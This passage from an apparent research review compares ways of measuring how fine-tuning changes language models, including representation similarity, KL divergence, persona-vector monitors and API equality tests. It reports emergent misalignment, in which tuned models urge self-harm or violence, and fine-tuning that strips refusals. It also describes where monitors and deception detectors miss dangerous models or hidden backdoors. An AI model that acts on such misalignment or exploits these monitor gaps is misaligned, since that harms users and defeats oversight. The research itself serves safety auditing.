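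If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity between the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of units in the last layer. The theorem has several conditions:

- The vectors for the chosen inputs, and for all labels but one, must span the whole space.
- The relative log-probabilities must vary across inputs and across labels.
- The covariance matrices in the calculation must be invertible.

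Even when these hold, the limit is loose. For a model with 4,096 units, it gives no information unless ε is below about 0.00012, and the image classifiers were not close enough for it to be useful.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with a simpler quantity, the logit distance. It is the root-mean-square difference between the two models' scores before they are converted to probabilities, with each model's scores shifted to sum to zero. In the cat example it is 3.1, and it stays the same if both models become more confident while still disagreeing ninefold. A small logit distance guarantees similar representations, again provided that the vectors span the space, but the guarantee is weaker if they barely span it.

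KL divergence bounds the logit distance only if no label's probability falls below some floor τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 0.00001, so at a KL divergence of one millionth of a nat, the bound still allows a logit distance of about 7. Real models assign most tokens far lower probabilities, which makes the bound even looser.

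The follow-up also tested what a student model inherits from a teacher it is trained to copy. The teacher classified bird images, and a linear readout of its activations identified attributes such as crest colour 92% of the time. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities by minimising KL divergence classified the birds slightly better than the teacher did, but the same kind of readout identified the attribute only 6% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. For students trained on logit distance, it identified the attribute 72% to 75% of the time. These were image models with only ten units in the last layer, and no one has yet made the comparison on language models.

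A developer therefore can't infer matching internals from matching outputs, or use that inference to claim that the tuned model has kept the reference model's goals. The theorem does not show that the goals differ either. Both constructed models choose the same label every time, so by a behavioural definition their goals are the same on those inputs. However, a detector that reads signs of deception from the reference model's activations may fail on a model with almost identical outputs but different internals, and the two models may respond differently to the same further training.

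Both papers cover only the last layer. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends near-matching to earlier layers if the later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much. Fine-tuning starts from the reference model's arrangement of clusters, so it is less likely to shuffle them than training from scratch.

### Similarity scores that move on their own

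Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, tested whether CKA can change while a network's behaviour stays the same. They took an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to change the CKA between its own layers while preserving its outputs. They could raise or lower the similarity between all layers, and accuracy stayed at 85.4% or 85.5%. They also made the chart of layer-by-layer similarities look like a Christmas tree or a sword, with almost no loss of accuracy.

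A single input can also sharply lower CKA. Davari and colleagues copied a layer's activations on 10,000 images and moved one image's activations far from the rest. CKA between the original and the copy dropped steeply, although the activations for the other 9,999 images were identical. Moving the activations for a whole class of images lowered CKA similarly over a shorter distance, even though the same linear classifier could still classify the images in both versions with over 90% accuracy.

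A high score can be just as misleading. CKA was high between the early layers of a trained network and those of one with random weights, though their filters looked nothing alike and the trained filters were more useful. Davari and colleagues also cite Ding and colleagues, who found that removing the weaker directions from a layer's activations hardly changed CKA but made it significantly harder to read information from the layer. The example with the second unit set to zero shows the same problem on a small scale.

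If, as these results suggest, an optimizer can set CKA almost independently of accuracy, a developer who penalises low CKA during training may get a high score without the stability it was meant to represent. In an audit of ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, nobody is optimizing the score, and Davari and colleagues say some of the problematic transformations may not arise in many applications. They advise particular caution with downloaded models whose training history is unknown, and recommend using several measures together.

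The *ReSi* benchmark (2024) applies six tests to 24 similarity measures, using language, image and graph models. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) explains that two of the tests check whether pairs of models with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions. The models in those two tests differ only in their random starting point, so a good result is little evidence that a measure would detect the loss of refusals after fine-tuning.

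### Behaviour changes quickly and representations slowly

The measured distance between representations can depend on when during fine-tuning the models are compared, as well as on the choice of measure. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* that fine-tuning can suppress a behaviour long before it alters the representations behind it.

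Most of the paper's evidence comes from a synthetic language with a known grammar, in which each symbol expands into lower-level symbols by one of several interchangeable rules. The researchers trained small transformers on the full grammar, deleted half of the rules, and continued training on text that used only the other half. To test the representations, they replaced one permitted expansion in a sentence with a deleted one of the same meaning and compared the model's activations on the two versions.

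The models soon produced deleted rules only rarely. But their activations on the two versions stayed nearly identical for orders of magnitude more training steps, and the models could still use deleted rules that appeared in the context to predict what came next. This ability faded only much later.

Suppression and the decay of representations depend differently on the learning rate η. After t steps, a steady push moves the weights in proportion to η × t, whereas random fluctuations partly cancel and move them in proportion to η × √t. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should therefore make a change caused by a steady push take 10 times as many steps, and a change caused by accumulated noise 100 times as many. Across three learning rates, suppression matched the prediction for a steady push, and the decay of representations matched the prediction for accumulated noise. Changing the loss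 function to remove the steady push on suppressed tokens did not change how quickly the representations decayed.

Penalizing weight distance from the original model did not slow the suppression, but it delayed or prevented the loss of the old representations. This is useful if the developer wants to keep old abilities available, but undesirable for unlearning.

Luo and colleagues saw the same separation outside the synthetic grammar. They trained a transformer on English and French, then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representations of French began to degrade only after about step 100. Before that point, returning to French text restored the language immediately. Code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters showed a similar gap in limited cases. All this training narrowed what the models already did, so the results may not apply to training that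 teaches new harmful behaviour, or to reinforcement learning.

Soon after training starts, a model's behaviour can thus change a lot while the representation distance is still small. If the suppressed behaviour was refusal, as in the experiments of Guo and colleagues, a developer who relied on the distance would wrongly conclude that the model was still safe. If the suppressed behaviour was harmful, the small distance is a sign that a little more training could bring it back.

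### The amount of movement and its direction

The total distance between two models' activations combines harmless and harmful changes. Suppose the first of two coordinates tracks a harmful trait, and one update shifts the average activations by (0.3, 5) while another shifts them by (2, 0.5). The first shift is longer (5.0 compared with 2.1), but the second moves the activations more than six times as far towards the trait.

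Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, make it possible to measure this in a real model. Someone describes a trait in plain language, and an automated procedure prompts the model to show it and then to suppress it. The persona vector is the average activation in the first case minus the average in the second, as Lambert explains. To measure a change, we take the shift in average activations between the reference and tuned models, Δ, and compute its projection onto the persona vector v:

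Δ·v / ‖v‖

A large positive value means that the model has moved towards the trait.

There is good evidence that such directions affect behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, took a direction for misalignment from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when random directions were added. Removing the direction from a model fine-tuned on harmful data cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, so the direction accounted for much, but not all, of the behaviour.

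In another case, the sign of the shift matched the outcome. After training on insecure code, low-rank versions of a 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers up to 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the fully fine-tuned version. The cosine between the shift and the misalignment direction was +0.17 for a rank-1 update and −0.10 for full fine-tuning, a difference in sign that an unsigned distance cannot show.

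In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of amount and direction. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. For each measure, they used four training datasets to fit a formula that predicts the misalignment rate, then tested the formula on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. Besides a single "evil" persona vector, they used seven directions together: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence.

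| Measure | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the LoRA weight update | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Length of the average activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Projection onto the "evil" vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Projections onto seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The "evil" projection caught most of the cases that total distance missed, but it raised many more false alarms. The seven traits had few misses and few false alarms. Their number alone doesn't explain this, since seven unrelated directions, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

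But the advantage of the seven traits depends on the fitted formula. The figures in the last row come from a nonlinear formula, while the "evil" projection in the table used a linear one. A linear formula using the seven traits missed 16.6% and wrongly flagged 21.1%.

The direction of movement does not always distinguish safe from dangerous training. In the Llama and Gemma models, training on harmless mathematics and training on bad medical advice moved the seven trait scores in almost the same direction, and differed only in the size of the movement. Size alone was also insufficient, because two Llama checkpoints that had moved equally far along the main direction of change gave 4.0% and 29.2% misaligned answers.

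Nghiem and colleagues also trained each model on harmful advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. For Llama, the harmless training moved the trait scores 72% as far as the harmful training did. Yet at most 0.5% of any model's answers were misaligned after harmless training, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after harmful training. A distance threshold would have to fall within a narrow gap to separate the two kinds of training.

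The monitor gave little advance warning. Across 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test in 16, earlier in four and later in four. It also transferred poorly to some new conditions. Applied unchanged to full fine-tuning, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints, and on a larger Qwen model it missed all of them until it was refitted. It was unreliable on models that started out misaligned.

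### Traits that nobody has named

A projection can detect only movement towards a trait that someone has already described. If fine-tuning made a model more loyal to a particular company, the change might not show up along any of Nghiem and colleagues' seven directions. They measured activations on 115 neutral prompts, so their method could also miss a backdoor whose trigger is absent from those prompts. They did not test hidden backdoors.

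Naming a trait may not be enough to extract a direction for it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found traits for which the standard procedure failed, although a vector borrowed from a related fine-tuned model sometimes worked. It leaves open whether its map of traits still holds after fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions taken from early in the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model could still steer the finished chat model, which suggests that a fixed direction can keep its meaning through a lot of training.

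Another approach is to search for whatever has changed most in the model's activations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* does this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranks the features by how much their average activation shifts between models and keeps the 200 with the largest increases as candidates. This approach doesn't require naming a trait in advance, but researchers still have to work out what the features mean and whether they cause the behaviour. When Nghiem and colleagues used autoencoder features as a ready-made monitor, the best version missed 31.8% of the dangerous checkpoints, more than plain activation distance did.

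## Experiments that compare the measures directly

Most experiments so far tested one or two measures each, on different models and for different kinds of harm, so they don't show which measure is better. A few studies have computed several measures for the same tuned models, or tried several penalties in the same training setup. Some of these studies looked at lost abilities and others at changed goals, and KL divergence usually did better than weight or activation distance for both. But for changed goals, its usefulness depends heavily on the prompts.

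### What predicts forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measure that would predict how much a model forgets of its old abilities, whatever the training method.

One experiment compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Each model was then tested on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered areas including general knowledge, common sense and coding. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task and left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but lowered the benchmark scores a good deal, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

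Finding the cause took more runs than was practical with a language model, so the researchers built a toy version. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and of handwritten digits. For digits, any answer of the right parity counted as correct, so "0", "2" and "8" were all correct for a picture of a 4. This imitates a chatbot, which can often give many equally good responses. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone, using five training methods and about 500 runs for each (counting saved checkpoints), and recorded how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

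For each measure, they fitted a quadratic curve that predicts forgetting from the distance. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Distance from the original network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weight distance, spectral norm | 0.58 |
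| Weight distance, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight distance, L1 | 0.34 |
| Activation distance, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation distance, L1 | 0.52 |

They computed the four output distances on the digits, and not on the clothing pictures whose loss they wanted to predict.

The Fisher-weighted result is a little surprising. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on images from the old task, which are the ones that matter here, so half the squared distance should approximate the KL divergence on those images. But the approximation holds only for small changes to the network, and the changes in many of these runs may have been too large.

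The same activation distance corresponded to different amounts of forgetting, depending on the training method. However, activation distance did distinguish the methods in a language model. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept a similarity of 0.94 to the original on a version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning fell to 0.56.

The rank of the update has no R² because every method changed the weights at full rank. The number of changed weights was an artefact of the number format. An earlier paper had argued that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a network, and Shenfeld and colleagues at first saw the same sparsity. They traced it to bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In this format the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so if a training step adds 0.001 to a weight of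 1, the result rounds back to 1. The same training with 32-bit numbers gave equally good models without this sparsity. An auditor's count of changed weights may therefore reflect the number format.

The number of trained weights is no better a guide. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) trained LoRA adapters of rank 8 to 256 on Llama 2 7B Chat. He measured forgetting by how poorly the tuned model predicted the original model's output on encyclopaedia text. The better a model fitted its new data, the more it forgot. One straight line described this relationship well across all the ranks (R² of 0.95 on one dataset and 0.97 on the other), so a smaller adapter forgot less only to the extent that it fitted the new data less well.

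Test scores can also miss changes in a model. In one check, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on a set of hard multiple-choice questions only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the tuned model gave the same answer as the original on just 67.2% of the questions. It had started getting some right and others wrong, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average.

### Why reinforcement learning stays close

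Such a correlation might not mean that KL divergence contributes to forgetting. The toy task allowed a better test because many different ways of labelling the digits solve it perfectly.

Suppose the original network, shown a picture of a 4, gives a probability of 12% to each of the five even digits and 8% to each of the odd ones. The smallest change that makes it perfectly accurate is to drop the odd digits and give each even digit 20%, which has a reverse KL divergence of −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats. Training it to label every even digit "0" also makes it perfectly accurate, but the divergence is −ln 0.12, or 2.1 nats. Reinforcement learning tends towards the smaller change because it only reweights answers that the network already gives, while supervised fine-tuning moves the network towards whichever answers the labels specify.

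When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the closest perfect labelling for each picture, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's results. So the policy that training arrives at seems to matter more than the algorithm. They also prove that reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the perfect policy nearest the starting point in reverse KL, but the proof assumes conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

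In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their tests of old abilities included two safety datasets. Models trained with reinforcement learning again forgot less, because they learned from their own current responses. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning could give much of the same benefit if the model wrote new training responses at the start of each pass through the data, but not if the original model had written all of them.

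A low KL divergence can be a sign of gentle training even when no KL penalty produced it. This distinction matters when turning the correlation into a training method, because adding a KL penalty and training on the model's own responses are different interventions.

### Does the pattern hold in language models?

Shenfeld and colleagues report an R² of 0.71 between KL divergence and forgetting in their language models, and they attribute the extra scatter to noise in the estimates. Their table of rival measures uses results from the toy network alone, so it is weak evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting better than weight distance by a similar margin in a language model.

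Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the pattern on a different kind of training. They taught chat models the contents of either 5,000 invented news passages that contradict older facts or 3,226 biomedical texts. For each chat model and set of documents, they used six tuned versions to correlate the KL divergence per token on the training documents with the loss of two abilities the model already had.

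| Model | Training documents | Correlation with lost instruction following | Correlation with lost mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Invented news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Invented news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On the news passages, a larger divergence was associated with more forgetting, as expected, but on the biomedical texts it was associated with less forgetting in three of the four cases.

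Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that the samples are small. With six models, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.81 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of these comes close. Still, an R² of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84. If the true correlation were that strong here, a result of −0.55 would be very unlikely, about three standard deviations away. So the retest counts against a universal law, although it can't show what the real relationship is. The biomedical texts also caused less forgetting, which left little to predict. Llama's score for following instructions, for example, didn't change at all after ordinary fine-tuning on them.

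They also tried a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1, and its effect varied just as much. After training on the news passages, mathematics scores were as follows:

| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37.2 | 23.9 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.9 | 24.5 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.9 | 14.7 | 16.1 |

The penalty preserved nearly all of the smallest model's ability but very little of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's. The Llama model followed instructions slightly worse with the penalty than without it.

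Their own method uses a KL divergence as the whole training objective. The original model reads the start of a document and predicts the next sentence. The model in training has to match those predictions without seeing the start, so it must learn the content. When they chose learning rates that limited forgetting for both methods, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly answered 44.2% of questions about the news passages after training with their method and 36.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. It kept about as much of its mathematical ability with either method. As with reinforcement learning, the training target is something the original model would produce, though here it produces it after reading the start of the document.

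The models declined most in abilities they had gained after pretraining, such as following instructions. In three of the four models, the size of the earlier gain correlated with the later loss at 0.83 or higher. Models also learn to refuse requests largely after pretraining. Padmanabhan and colleagues did not test refusals, but the fine-tuning attacks described earlier suggest that refusals are just as fragile.

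### Penalties and the overlap between tasks

It is odd that a divergence measured on new prompts should predict a loss on old ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a guarantee in the form that theory would suggest. If D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task, H the response length and B the range of the reward, then the average reward on the old task changes by at most

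B × √(H × D / 2)

Pinsker's inequality, applied to whole responses, limits how much the average reward can differ between two models. For a reward between 0 and 1, responses of 500 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token, the limit is 0.16. To guarantee this limit on an old task, the divergence must be measured on that task. The usual penalty applies to divergence on the new task, and it can prevent forgetting only if the two tasks' data are close enough, according to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*.

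*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compares several penalties directly and gives an example where the measures are close. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts that the original model had known. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned 95% of the new facts but answered only 78% of the questions about these old facts correctly. When the training data contained no new facts, it still answered 96% of them correctly.

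The model kept 91% of the old facts and learned nearly as many new ones when training penalized forward KL from a copy of the model that had learned only the question format. It kept between 78% and 84% when the researchers instead used an L2 penalty on the weights, EWC, LoRA at several ranks or weight decay (which shrinks all weights towards zero). EWC was at some disadvantage because the researchers didn't have the original pretraining data and had to estimate EWC's Fisher matrix from a sample of known facts.

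The researchers computed the KL penalty on the training questions, yet it protected facts that never appeared there. This is probably because new facts interfere with similar old ones. When the researchers taught the model the locations of invented cities with city-like names, it began making mistakes about real cities. When they used random identifiers instead, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts, so resemblance to old facts mattered much more than the number of new ones. A penalty computed on new data can therefore protect similar old knowledge, but this gives no reason to expect that a penalty computed on spreadsheet tasks would preserve a model's refusals.

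### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case in which a narrow change in training changes a model's behaviour well beyond the training topic. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money, in answer to questions unrelated to code. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad advice in many fields, with reinforcement learning, and even with data about unusual aesthetic tastes.

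Limiting an update to low rank does not prevent the effect. A single rank-1 adapter can produce it, and Kaczér and colleagues report that rank-1 adapters in a few layers did so consistently in models as small as half a billion parameters.

Adapter rank is also a poor guide to how bad the result will be. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets, always with rank-32 adapters and the same settings. They scored the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B. The Qwen model's unusual architecture may explain part of its resistance, since the adapters reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Without that model, the averages still range from 0.08 to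 0.57.

### A smaller change in weights and a larger change in outputs

Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work that may explain why a model trained on bad medical advice also goes wrong on other subjects. That work found that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller change in the weights than becoming narrowly misaligned, and that broad misalignment is more stable.

Researchers found it difficult to train a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not separate the two behaviours. With one bad example in six, the model still became broadly misaligned, and with a smaller share it learned neither behaviour well.

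With a KL penalty on other subjects, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The researchers had GPT-4o turn the medical examples into parallel ones about subjects such as finance, with good and bad answers, and penalised divergence from the original chat model on those examples. The penalty discouraged changes on other subjects but left the model free to change on medical questions.

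This produced a narrow and a broad version to compare in three forms: a single vector added to the activations, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. In each form, the broad version fitted the medical training data better, usually with a smaller norm. Random noise in the trained weights also harmed it less. Yet its KL divergence from the original model was about twice the narrow version's, on both general and medical questions. The gap on general questions was expected, because the penalty had limited the narrow version's divergence there. The gap on medical questions is more informative because the penalty did not cover them.

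A broad model, which goes wrong on every subject, can fit medical data better than a narrow model, which goes wrong only on medical questions. The researchers suggested a reason but had not tested it. A narrow model has to recognise when a question is medical, and an occasional miss raises the training loss sharply. For example, a narrow model might give the bad answer in the data a probability of 90% on most questions but only 1% on the one in twenty that it misjudges, while a broad model gives it 80% every time. The narrow model has the higher average probability (86%), but its average loss is also higher, at 0.33 nats compared with 0.22 for the broad model.

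Weight distance and KL divergence therefore rank the two versions in opposite order. A penalty on the norm of the update would push training towards the broad version, while a KL penalty would push it towards the narrow one.

When the researchers removed the penalty and kept training the narrow model on the medical data, it became broadly misaligned again. With a weak penalty, a model could give no misaligned answers to the general questions but start giving them when the researchers scaled up its trained weights. The model had therefore learned the broad change, and the penalty had only kept it too small to show. This did not happen with stronger penalties.

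### Five defences compared

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can't design a penalty for each dataset, so Kaczér and colleagues tested defences that need no knowledge of the customer's subject. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful code or on harmful legal, medical or security advice. They computed the KL penalty on the training data itself, with a coefficient of 0.1. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, where lower is better, and to held-out questions from the training subject, which shows how well the model learned the training data.

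| Defence | Legal data: general | Legal data: same subject | Medical data: general | Medical data: same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 22.7 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| KL penalty | 2.2 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| Penalty on activation distance | 26.8 | 22.0 | 20.2 | 51.3 |
| Steering with an "evil" persona vector | 1.0 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 29.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 16.5 | 18.1 | 9.8 | 52.5 |
| 5% safe examples, chosen at random | 2.3 | 21.2 | 4.4 | 52.0 |
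| 5% safe examples, chosen by loss | 0.8 | 21.7 | 1.5 | 52.4 |

Two of the defences supply the bad trait during training so that there is less pressure on the weights to learn it. Steering adds a persona vector to the activations, and inoculation prompting tells the model that it is an evil assistant. The defence in the last row uses examples on which deliberately misaligned models have a much higher loss than the aligned model. This gap in loss is the per-token average of the log-ratio between the models' probabilities, and KL divergence is an average of the same log-ratio. The defence uses this comparison between models to select data, not as part of the training objective.

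The KL penalty removed over 90% of the general misalignment on all four datasets, even though it applied only to the training data. A possible explanation is that a broadly misaligned model diverges more than a narrow one even on medical questions, as in the comparison of narrow and broad versions. A penalty on medical data alone would then still favour the narrow model.

With a coefficient of 0.03, the model learned the medical data fully, but 10.3% of its answers to general questions were still misaligned. With 0.3, none were misaligned, but bad answers to medical questions fell to 6.6%. No coefficient tested removed the general misalignment while leaving the narrow learning intact. The penalty on other subjects did both, though on a different model. This suggests that the choice of prompts matters at least as much as the strength of the penalty.

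The penalty on activation distance had almost no effect at any of five strengths from 0.01 to 1. The strengths were probably too low, because a penalty that held the activations in place should also have slowed learning on the training subject, and this one didn't. The result therefore doesn't show that activation distance can't work.

Each figure comes from a single training run. The paper reports two results for the same KL setting on the legal data, 2.2% and 3.0% misaligned answers, so differences of about one percentage point between the better defences mean little. The gap between 25% and 2% is far too large to be explained by this variation. Results were similar for a 32-billion-parameter model, where the KL penalty cut general misalignment from 40.8% to 5.8% on legal data and from 35.4% to 2.5% on medical data.

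### The cost to harmless learning

The harmless arithmetic task mentioned earlier swaps the meanings of operators, so that "+" might mean "multiply". Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three swapped versions from about zero to between 30% and 38%. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at zero or 1%, while with every other defence tested, the model learned the task as well as it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

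That failure is larger than one would expect from a coefficient of 0.1. If, on a single token, the original model is almost certain of the ordinary answer and gives the new one a probability of one in a million, minimising the training loss plus 0.1 times the forward KL raises the new answer's probability to 91%. With reverse KL, it rises to 69%. So a model that learns nothing has probably not reached the optimum, either because training was too short or because the code weighted the penalty by more than 0.1.

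A more realistic test used questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model got none right. Accuracy rose to 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 44.6% with a KL penalty added. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds and confirmed gains for persona vectors and inoculation prompting, but they did not retest the KL penalty, so its small improvement may be luck. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy averaged over three seeds was 90.7% without a penalty, 87.7% with a KL coefficient of 0.1, and 61.3% with a coefficient of 1, which was below the model's 66.3% before training.

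Kaczér and colleagues recommend using the safe examples chosen by loss, which prevented most of the misalignment and left both harmful and harmless learning intact. The model trained with them gave more incoherent answers than the one trained with the KL penalty (15.0% compared with 2.3% on legal data), but fewer than the model with no defence.

A penalty on drift along a single direction can also reduce misalignment with less loss of accuracy than a KL penalty. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studies subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that don't seem to express it. After ordinary fine-tuning, 29.6% of responses were misaligned. A KL penalty strong enough to cut this to 3.6% also lowered accuracy on the training task by 12.3 points. A penalty on drift along one trait direction cut it to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy, although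 the result varied a good deal between runs. To use this penalty, the developer has to know which trait to watch for.

### Predicting a loss and preventing a new goal

Forward KL was the best predictor of forgetting in the toy network, but as shown earlier, it is much more sensitive to lost behaviour than to new behaviour. Training on the legal data raised the share of misaligned answers to general questions from 0.08% to 25.3%. An increase this large requires at least 1.24 nats of reverse KL but only 0.29 nats of forward KL.

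Forgetting is also easier to predict because the damage is spread widely. If new facts disturb neighbouring ones, a larger disturbance generally means more errors, so a single number can track it. When a model's goal changes, the kind of change matters as well as the size. The broad version of the medical model had only about twice the divergence of the narrow one, and a different learning rate or a longer run could plausibly make as much difference. An auditor who saw only the larger figure could not tell whether the model was broadly misaligned or was a narrow one that had been trained more thoroughly.

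The behavioural score that researchers use to detect the new goal can miss other changes in a model. Kaczér and colleagues asked eight questions in three formats each. Domingues and colleagues found that averages on the same eight questions could be zero even for a dataset that had clearly changed the models. For example, training on insecure code gave a rate of 0.00 but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination on their scale. Among pairs of tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour. A penalty that brings this rate close to zero may therefore leave other changes in place.

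None of these studies compared all the measures on the same models to see how well each predicts a changed goal, as Shenfeld and colleagues did for forgetting. The monitoring experiment by Nghiem and colleagues came closest, but it did not include KL divergence. The 104 tuned models from Domingues and colleagues would suit such a test well. Researchers could compute forward and reverse KL for each model, on both the training prompts and unrelated ones, and see which of the four values best predicts the shift in behaviour.

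## Comparing two models in an audit

An auditor comparing two models can ask whether they differ at all, how far apart they are, or what one does that the other doesn't. A developer who has just fine-tuned a model already knows it changed, but a regulator or customer may not, because they use the model only through an API, a service that accepts prompts and returns responses.

### Testing for any change

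Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test for people in this position. The auditor collects responses to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the API, then tests whether both samples could have come from the same distribution. The test uses a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

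The similarity of two responses to a prompt depends on how many positions have the same token in both. Suppose one model answers a question "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, while another gives each answer half the time. Two answers match with probability 0.82 if both come from the first model, and with probability 0.5 if both come from the second or one comes from each. The MMD is therefore 0.82 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.32. It would be zero for identical models.

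The MMD calculated from small samples is rarely exactly zero, even when the model hasn't changed. The auditor therefore pools the responses, splits them randomly into two groups many times, and recalculates the MMD each time. If the original MMD is larger than 95% of the recalculated values, the auditor reports a change. When nothing has changed, this test has a 5% risk of a false alarm.

The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked, using 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses to each. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 small training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. They also tested 31 commercial endpoints (specific models at specific providers) that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had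 released, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

The measure of similarity determines which changes the test can find. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. If the measure compares responses position by position, the MMD is zero because both models give "yes" half the time at each position, even though they never give the same answer. A measure that counts only exact matches would detect this difference, but long responses hardly ever match exactly, so the test would need far more samples. If the measure records only whether an answer is correct, the test can find only changes in accuracy.

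Token probabilities contain more information than sampled text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the letter "x" and compared the average log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They tested this method on 290 altered versions of five small models. The AUC in the table is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

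| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
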